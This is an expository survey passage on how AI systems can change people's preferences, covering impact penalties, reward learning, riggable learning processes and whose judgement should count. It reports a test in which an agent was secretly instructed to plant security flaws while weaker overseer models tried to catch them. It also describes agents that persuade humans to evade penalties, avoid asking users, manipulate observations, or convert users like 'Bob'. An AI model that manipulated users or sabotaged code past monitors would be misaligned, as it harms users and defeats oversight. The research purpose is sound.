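All inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a harmless default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car whose driving system does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if inaction would crash the car, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled anyway.

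A chatbot talking to someone in distress is in a similar position, because people react to silence. If the user would be distraught without a reply, a reply that leaves them equally distraught counts as having no impact, and one that calms them counts as having a large impact. Lindner and colleagues also note that, with rollouts, an agent planning to jump has to evaluate the jump as if it could not then prepare to land. A therapist bot that raises a painful memory would likewise have to evaluate that message as if it would never send another.

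A system can also affect people just by being there. Someone who knows that an assistant is available may stop memorizing things or asking friends for advice, even on days when the assistant does nothing. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an early impact measure that includes this effect, because it compares the world with one where nobody ever turned the agent on. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a do-nothing policy, which leaves this effect out.

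Small actions can also have large and unpredictable consequences. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. Conversation seems likely to spread effects similarly, since a remark to one person may reach dozens of others. If all these effects count as impact, every message carries a heavy penalty and the agent does best to say nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting consequences.

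Naiff and Goel suggest counting only predictable effects. Lindner and colleagues recommend an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein: comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular histories. Random events unrelated to the agent would then largely average out. A single remark whose effects are mostly random would barely change the probabilities, but a recommender's small push on millions of readers would still change them, as it should. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

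Penalties for side effects are hard to apply to teaching and therapy, because the goal is a large effect on the person. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller will produce a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless oxygen, because the penalty depends only on the amount. A penalty on changes in a student's mind has the same defect if explaining an idea changes the student as much as indoctrinating them does.

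Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes the wrong change in these cases. It penalizes a tutor for a reading lesson that lasts, because learning to read is hard to reverse, but it doesn't penalize a recommender for converting Bob as long as he would eventually recover.

Adjusting the weight does not solve this. The tutor stays silent if the weight is too high, and the penalty has little effect if it is too low. Designers could start high and lower the weight until the tutor begins to teach, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may take the tutor straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

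Offsetting is also worse when people are involved. A tutor that earns its reward when a student passes an exam could reduce its later penalties by confusing the student again. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change may do severe harm, because people have made decisions based on it. But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues cite a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline gives the robot no credit for closing the door, and would give a chatbot none for correcting a false impression it had created.

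An agent can even use people to get around the penalty. Attainable utility preservation limits growth in the agent's own abilities, but Armstrong showed that an agent can avoid such limits by building a second agent that the penalty does not cover. Naiff and Goel note that the first agent could instead persuade a human to do what it wants.

### Counting what happens to other people

One response is to measure effects on other people directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward for how well others will do after it finishes:

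α₁ × the agent's own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others

In one of their gridworlds, two agents each need the only key to a workshop. If α₂ is zero, the learning agent leaves with the key, scoring −24 while the other scores −123. A value of α₂ just above 0.011 is enough to make it return the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90. If α₂ is above 1, it waits and lets the other agent go first.

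A larger α₂ is not always better. In another example, the shortest path to an exit runs through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. With a small weight on the owner's reward, the agent takes a longer route. With a large one, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route too. Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant that counts only losses relative to the start, so the agent has no reason to go out of its way to help.

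For Bob, designers must decide whose reward to use. If they give his two sets of scores equal probability, doing nothing averages (10 − 100)/2 = −45 per step and showing the content averages (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, so the system shows it. *Be Considerate* also has a worst-case version, which uses whichever set of scores gives the lower value. That version produces a tie, because each action has a worst score of −100. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how to estimate other people's rewards realistically or how to compare rewards measured on different scales.

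*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids having to know other agents' rewards by projecting some of the agent's own rewards onto them, which the paper acknowledges is an extra assumption. This may be reasonable for two robots that are both rewarded for avoiding collisions, but a recommender can't use its own reward, clicks, to work out what it is like for Bob to become a conspiracy theorist.

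Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency, so the measure no longer depends on the acting agent's own abilities. This would help against a system that isolates someone or hides information they need, but less against persuasion, because someone can keep all their options and lose the desire to use them. Influenced Bob, for example, can still turn off the conspiracy content but no longer wants to.

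*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) comes closest to protecting the mind itself. It concerns unintended changes in what others know or believe, such as when a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards and people no longer know where things are. Klassen and colleagues extend an existing method so that an agent avoids some of these effects in certain cases, and they say the general problem remains open. A person's belief about the kitchen is right or wrong depending on where the plates are, but no such fact can show which of Bob's two sets of preferences is correct.

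### Asking what the system may change

Designers could also ask people which changes they accept. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh describe the world as a list of features, a few of which the agent may change freely, and have the agent ask its supervisor about the others. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when an impact measure is high, the agent should ask for feedback instead of being penalized.

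Of these replies, asking suits tutoring and therapy best, because it can separate changes a person wants from equally large changes they don't. A student might agree to learn statistics but not to adopt the tutor's politics. However, asking requires a list of features, and Krakovna and colleagues say this is why such methods are not yet general. There is no agreed list of features for a mind, and its parts may change together, as in the mace example.

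As with freezing Bob's first preferences, the result depends on when the system asks. The agent also has to recognise when it should ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested small language-model agents on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask.

Naiff and Goel propose having a model learn from human feedback what counts as a large impact. They expect people to agree more about whether a change is large than about whether it is good, and suggest treating an action as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. This could help with Bob, since both versions of him might agree that becoming a conspiracy theorist is a big change even though they disagree about whether it is welcome. A tutor would still face a penalty for teaching successfully, though. Naiff and Goel also warn that the model may learn to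 manipulate the check.

### Calibrated conservatism and language-model agents

Work on side effects in language-model agents has mostly concerned the tools they use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes tests that run risky actions in an emulated environment and guards that work while the agent runs. One guard, POLAR, blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse, and another, Progent, limits each call to the permissions it needs. Guards like these can stop an agent from deleting files, but they are much less suited to a long conversation, where no single reply looks dangerous but the effects on the person add up.

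Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation more directly. Their method replaces the auxiliary rewards with the scores of several overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other source of a number. At each step, the main agent gives every candidate action a a utility U(s, a), and each overseer gives it a score q_i(s, a). One candidate, a₀, is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

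U(s, a) − λ × the sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

Designers do not have to guess λ, because the system adjusts it after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The system becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a run of good ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other candidate from it at least slightly.

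The test of the method used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

| Setting | Selected patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
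|---|---|---|
| Always choose the cautious default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the stronger one close to the target, but considerably fewer problems were solved as a result. This is good evidence that the calibration works with current kinds of agents, and it addresses the difficulty of choosing a weight. But the loss in this test was a flaw planted in code, so the test provides no evidence about changes in people.

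A second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and betrayal. The five overseers included one for honesty and one for autonomy. In one game, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% without oversight and 10.9% with oversight and a target of 10%. Its average game reward fell from 54 to 49. The loss counted violations beyond those of the least harmful available action. The things protected here include people, but only fictional ones, and the loss depends on what the agent does to them and does not measure how their beliefs or preferences change.

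The method could cover real people if designers defined the loss as unwanted influence, but someone would have to report that influence. Suppose Bob reports it and the target is 5%. He complains the first time he sees conspiracy content. By the time the system shows it again, he has been influenced and reports no loss. After 100 steps of conspiracy content, the recorded loss is 1%, well below the target, and λ has been falling since the second step. The theorem still holds, but it applies to Bob's reports rather than to what has happened to him. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings the losses would come from a separate judge who can also be wrong.

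The assumption that the default is safe also fails for Bob. Influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −100, so the designers can count it as harmless only if they have already decided to disregard his influenced view.

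## Can a person's wishes be treated as a fact waiting to be learned?

Current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval both treat a person's evaluations as given. A natural repair is to assume that what the person really wants is a fixed fact the system does not yet know. Clicks, ratings and complaints are then evidence about that fact, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature of a room. Holding a match to the thermometer changes the reading without warming the room. Likewise, a system that accounted for its own influence on what the person says would gain nothing by manipulating it.

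### Learning a fixed reward function

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning a person's wishes as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the parameters of the reward function, θ, which never change. The robot has only a probability for each possible θ. Both receive the same reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching the robot.

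In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that read this as a plain preference for paperclips would make 90 more, for a total reward of about 48. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot understands the signal, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51, so the person does best by acting slightly against their own taste.

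Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The agent maximizes the expected value of

the sum of R(S_t; Θ*) over all later times t,

where Θ* stands for the intended reward parameters, which the agent never observes. It updates its beliefs about them with Bayes' rule:

P(Θ* | data) is proportional to P(data | Θ*) × P(Θ*).

The last term is the prior, the agent's belief before it has seen any data. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a person with those wishes would behave as this person did.

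The agent can change the data but not Θ*. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, because it needs the user's correction to do well. Neither kind of current-reward-function agent has that incentive.

How much Bob's approval reveals about his wishes depends on the likelihood the designers choose. If they know that conspiracy content makes anyone approve of it, they can write this into the likelihood, and Bob's approval after seeing the content then carries no information. Suppose instead they assume that Bob approves 90% of the time if he truly wants the content and 10% of the time if he doesn't. A system that starts with a 10% probability that he wants it moves to 50% after one approval and 90% after two. This system has no incentive to convert Bob, since it does not predict that the content will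 change his answers. But it may convert him by accident and then treat his answers as evidence of what he truly wants.

Everitt and colleagues also need adapted versions of their three assumptions, one of which is that data from the user does not directly affect the world. Charlie's case breaks that assumption even if the assistant knows his true wish for certain.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the approach at a larger scale, in a version of Minecraft where an assistant that doesn't know the plan helps someone build a structure. The assumption of a fixed goal suits this task because the builder starts with an assigned goal. Even here, the method needs a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant.

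### What would the person have said?

A counterfactual reward function is the one the person would have ended up with if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that function. If it is told to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own note. If it is told to maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note is pointless, because the note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

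The agent predicts the reward function that the safe policy would have produced and uses it to score what actually happens. According to Everitt and colleagues, this avoids specifying a likelihood. The agent can learn from experience what produces a person's feedback, provided the same stable causes are at work in the real and the imagined history.

If the safe policy is to do nothing, this approach protects a Bob who starts out natural, much as freezing his first preferences did. But the system may ignore changes it ought to respect. Suppose a fitness coach suggests a medical check-up, and the results make the user want a gentler programme. Had the coach stayed silent, as the safe policy requires, the user would not have had the check-up or changed their mind, so the coach keeps pursuing the harder programme.

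### Asking the parent who gives the better answer

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ. After any history h, the learned probability of R must then equal

the sum over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

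The agent's actions can change what it knows about its environment, but not which environment it is in.

A learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

In the running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 after learning the banker reward function and 1 after learning the doctor one. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the child believes about the parents.

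| The child's prior belief | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

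When the parents agree, asking either one reveals which world the child lives in. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking cannot shift the average, but no fact settles the right career if the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, and these can't both be the correct career in the same world.

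With the riggable prior, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. Asking her is now worse by both reward functions, but the child still does it, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, and asking the father yields only 1.

They also trained Q-learning agents on a small gridworld version, with money one step from the start, a stethoscope one step the other way, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent that asked nobody stayed evenly split between the two reward functions. For comparison, a counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given, which the researchers treated as correct.

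| Prior | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four combinations | Ask the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walk to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

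The last row is probably the most worrying for systems that serve people. The agent could predict the answer, and it avoided asking because hearing it would have reduced its reward. A coaching app might likewise never ask whether a user wants to cancel.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn 1 if its own colour wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward functions so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with the reward function "White wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

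Something similar could happen to people. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to prefer saving or spending. If it could turn savers into spenders and spenders into savers, the odds would stay even, but the assistant would gain whenever the user's circumstances made the opposite preference easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same average as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalence can be rather artificial. In the career example, it requires the true reward function to be one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents say banker, although neither parent recommended that combination.

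They also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. That is hard to do for an assistant whose users expect to correct it as they go.

### Behaviour does not separate wishes from mistakes

A direct learning agent never observes Θ*, so it cannot learn the likelihood from its data, and the designer has to supply that likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work that assumes people are "noisily" rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. Real mistakes are often systematic, so we might hope to learn people's wishes and their mistakes together from enough behaviour.

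Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's wishes cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents the person's wishes, and a planner p, which turns those wishes into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, here are four explanations of the same smoker's behaviour.

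| What the smoker wants | How the smoker acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Behaves the same way whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the action they like best |
| To do anything else | Always picks the action they like least |
| To be healthy and stop smoking | Plans sensibly, but cravings often win |

Most people would choose the last explanation, but a preference for simplicity favours the first three. Those need little more than a description of the behaviour, while the last also needs details about how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

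The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The result about reversal is firmer. Any explanation can be reversed by flipping the sign of the reward function and having the planner flip it back before acting. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it attributes the opposite wishes to the person.

Opposite wishes can also explain the same choice when the person is fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. We could watch what she does when she knows his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that behaviour would again involve assumptions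 about her rationality.

Economists have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. A common way to narrow the possibilities is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match how the world works. The paper calls this a strong assumption. It would be especially poor for a user whose beliefs a recommender has distorted.

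A good fit to the data does not confirm the designer's assumption either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model of noisy rationality can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The model then yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Inferring preferences is also harder when people are still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models them as learners whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks over time, and finds that in general their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state, not how they rank the others.

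*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an observer who sees a user's choices but not their outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user experiences a success rate of 60% + 20% = 80% and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 80% of the time, so the observer can never tell the two apart by watching. The proof covers biases that stay the same whatever the user believes. The paper leaves open whether watching could reveal confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already think.

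### Preferences that the question creates

Even a correct account of people's mistakes helps only if there is a settled wish behind the mistakes. Much psychological evidence suggests that people often form a preference when someone asks for it.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistencies in the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, but gave a differently worded request for much the same thing a 0. Among 281 comparisons of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

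The researchers also examined 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged that 57% involved no real preference, as with the greeting, and that 32% involved a preference constructed on the spot. One rater scored an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as unhelpful. The percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how common such cases are among all ratings.

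The instability also affects group verdicts. The less consistent raters tended to judge prompts as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

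The participants may still have had a preference. The texts were unfamiliar, the page did not show the two side by side, and some explanations matched the original choice even though the participant had reported nothing odd. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, people noticed swaps in 33–50% of trials when the subject was moral or political, compared with 13% for choices between faces. But the swaps also had lasting effects. People later favored the faces that had been swapped in, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

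If the wording of a question partly creates the answer, an assistant can influence the answer by choosing the wording, much as a child can by choosing which parent to ask. An assistant that gets more reward when patients choose surgery could describe the operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate, and then record the patient's preference. A counterfactual reward function would prevent this by fixing the wording in advance. The learning would then be uninfluenceable, but the preference it recorded would still depend on which wording the designers happened to choose.

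### Is there enough of a fact to learn?

A defender of direct learning can reply that some preferences are real even if others are not. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and suggest checking whether a preference lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a system could learn it as a weak one. This reply seems right for many everyday tasks, such as choosing between a clear answer and a muddled one. It helps less when the system influences the person, because the system can produce a stable preference, and influenced Bob might pass all four tests.

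A system could instead try to learn a person's deeper values rather than their passing wants. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research which finds that people across cultures organize their values around a small set of shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The research also finds that these values are relatively persistent and that they guide choices without uniquely determining them. Both versions of Bob may care about keeping their families safe, for instance, but disagree about whether conspiracy content helps, so knowing the shared value would not tell the system which of them to believe.

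Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People routinely judge each other's wishes and errors, and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions. If designers could write down a modest set, they might be able to learn the rest from data. For example, they might assume that a choice was a mistake if the person regrets it after learning the facts.

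This is the most promising of the replies, because it does not rely on observation alone to learn what a person wants. But its assumptions are open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. Applying a theory of error to Bob also means deciding which of his views is the error, and so choosing between his successive preferences.

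Labelling behaviour as a mistake can also give the system an incentive to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent maximizing an imperfectly rational person's true reward function would gain by overriding that person's choices, if it could. They acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The agent would have this incentive even if it had learned the person's wishes correctly.

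### Getting answers by unwelcome means

A system that treats a person's wishes as an unknown fact also has a reason to learn what they are. This is usually welcome, because the system asks before it acts. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully, and that uninfluenceable learning does not rule this out.

Milder methods can also be objectionable. To detect confirmation bias, Biechy and colleagues have the observer make an option fail several times in a row. Someone with the bias keeps choosing the option, while someone without it gives up. The test works in their model, but it requires sabotaging a person's efforts to see how they react.

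*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive can arise even when an assistant fully shares the user's goals. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She strongly prefers either machines built around graphics processors or machines built around ordinary ones, but the assistant does not know which. Both available machines are the ordinary kind, so her choice between them would reveal nothing useful about that preference. The assistant's best policy is to make one of them look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use the answer when it schedules her later jobs.

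The incentive disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely, or if she uses her choice between the similar machines as a code for the preference the assistant needs to know. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, and they point out that real communication takes time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its own learning process. The agent would then not resist if a user who disliked its methods switched off the learning and kept the current reward function. This works only if the user notices what the agent is doing, and the user in the computer example sees only an ordinary choice between two machines.

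## Whose judgement counts when an AI can change what a person wants?

If a person has no settled set of wishes for an AI system to learn, its designers have to decide which of the person's changing judgements the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare the options using a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
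- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions the system can take
- T, which gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ

An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, but here each cognitive state has its own. Each function scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state.

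Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The person's cognitive state may still change under that policy, in a pattern that Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of change more or less likely than it would be under the inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person.

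Someone has to choose what counts as inaction, just as someone has to choose the default policy in a path-specific objective. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as inaction because they expect an upvote-based recommender to do that by default. They admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait as the default, serving news would have counted as the influence.

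### When a person's possible selves disagree

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state if it earns the highest expected total reward when that state's reward function scores every step. A setting is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because the optimal policy with respect to natural Bob is never to show the content, while the optimal policy with respect to influenced Bob is always to show it.

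A setting can be unambiguous even when a person's scores change. In another example, a person in their first state gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to an influencing action. That action puts them in a second state, where they give 25 to inaction and 20 to the action. Inaction is best by both sets of scores, so the setting is unambiguous.

The definition covers only states that some policy could bring about, so whether a setting is ambiguous depends partly on what the system can do. If no available message could convert Bob, only natural Bob's view would count and there would be no ambiguity. Making a system more persuasive can therefore make an unambiguous setting ambiguous.

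### Why adding the mind to the state does not help

One reply is that designers only need to describe the state more fully. If they include Bob's cognitive state, they get an ordinary decision process with one reward function, which can score the same action differently depending on his cognitive state. This model is complete in the sense that it predicts everything that will happen, including every change in Bob.

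But the single reward function still has to assign one number to the step at which the system shows natural Bob the content. Natural Bob gives that step −100 and influenced Bob gives it 100. If designers choose −100 because Bob is natural at the time, they have decided that the person's current view should count, and if they leave the number open, they still have to decide whose view counts.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any rule for scoring whole histories. They include the full history in the state and set the reward to zero until the last step, when it equals the rule's score for that history. This works whether the rule favours natural Bob or influenced Bob, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

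The payoffs may not settle the choice either. Diana, the tired user of the AI personal trainer, has the same payoffs as Bob, and her cognitive state changes in the same way, so the two cases have the same mathematical structure. Someone might still think the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only the mathematical structure can give both answers.

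Designers could add more detail to the model, such as how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could record everything that matters morally. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives some support to this doubt, finding that methods which learn from people's choices are poor at revealing how and why those people's moral preferences changed.

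### Seven ways to pick a judge

The function r_t(θ) gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ_0, is in state θ_t at step t, and ends in state θ_H. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, seven of which work by choosing which states' scores to use.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Practice it resembles | Example that defeats it |
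|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of r_t(θ_t) | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Bob, when there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The sum of r_t(θ_H) | Language models trained on ratings of finished answers | Bob, even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The sum of r_t(θ_0) | Learning a reward function once, then using it over long interactions | Derek, the reluctant poet |
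| Natural-shift reward | The sum of r_t(θ), weighted by the probability of θ at step t if the system did nothing | Path-specific objectives with a policy baseline | Derek again |
| Constrained real-time reward | The sum of r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | None; Carroll and colleagues propose it | Diana, who never gets a nudge |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the current step only | Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote | Clickbait |
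| Privileged reward | The sum of r_t(θ*), where θ* is a state the designers consider correct | Methods that correct feedback for people's biases | Derek, if θ* is his ambitious state |

The eighth objective lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, according to all of the person's possible judgements.

The objectives match training practices only loosely, and a small design choice, such as where to put the rating button, can change which objective applies and therefore whose judgement counts. If a chatbot's users rate every message and training maximizes the total over a conversation, the setup resembles real-time reward. If users instead give one rating at the end, it resembles final reward. If each reply is trained only to earn a good rating for itself, it resembles myopic reward.

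### Real-time reward and the long-horizon theorem

Real-time reward can lead a system to act against the wishes of every version of the person, even though the best argument for it is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. In the example where both states favour inaction by five points, doing nothing for ten steps earns 50. The best plan under real-time reward earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185 by taking the influencing action nine times and then doing nothing at the last step.

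A defender could reply that the person is better off in the second state, where every score is 20 points higher. This is plausible if the scores measure happiness, but much less so if they measure approval of what the system does, because the person disapproves of the influence both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues consider this reply but would respect the person's consistent judgement.

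Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons covers settings with finitely many states, no randomness and two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second cannot return to the first. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward once the person is in the second cognitive state than any policy earns while the person stays in the first. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy moves the person into the second.

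The proof compares a one-off cost with a gain that keeps growing. In a finite setting without randomness, a system that follows a fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle of states, so its long-run average exists. Reaching the person and changing them takes a fixed number of steps and may cost some reward, C. After that, the system gains at least some amount ε per step, on average, over the best policy that leaves the person alone. After h steps its lead is roughly

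εh − C,

which eventually becomes positive and stays positive. There are only finitely many policies to beat, so beyond some horizon the system that changes the person is ahead of all of them.

Suppose Bob could never return to his natural state. If the system converts him, it loses 110 points at the first step, because it receives −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 points at every later step. Its gains exceed that loss after two more steps, which gives the familiar threshold of three steps.

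The theorem applies only if the higher average lasts. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them earns −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps but not for 16, because the rewards keep falling and their total drops below what leaving the person alone would earn.

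Discounting can also prevent the result. If the system values each step at γ times the previous one, always showing Bob the content beats doing nothing over an unlimited future only when γ is above 0.55. Discounting offers little protection in practice, because designers who want a system to plan ahead usually set γ close to 1.

### Judging from the end or from the beginning

Final reward relies on hindsight. People often understand an experience better once it is over, and a student may judge a course better after finishing it. But the system can change the person before they look back. With one step, real-time reward gives −100 for showing Bob the content, because he is natural when the system acts. Final reward gives 100, because he is already influenced when he judges it. Final reward never counts natural Bob's objection, so the system has no initial loss to make up.

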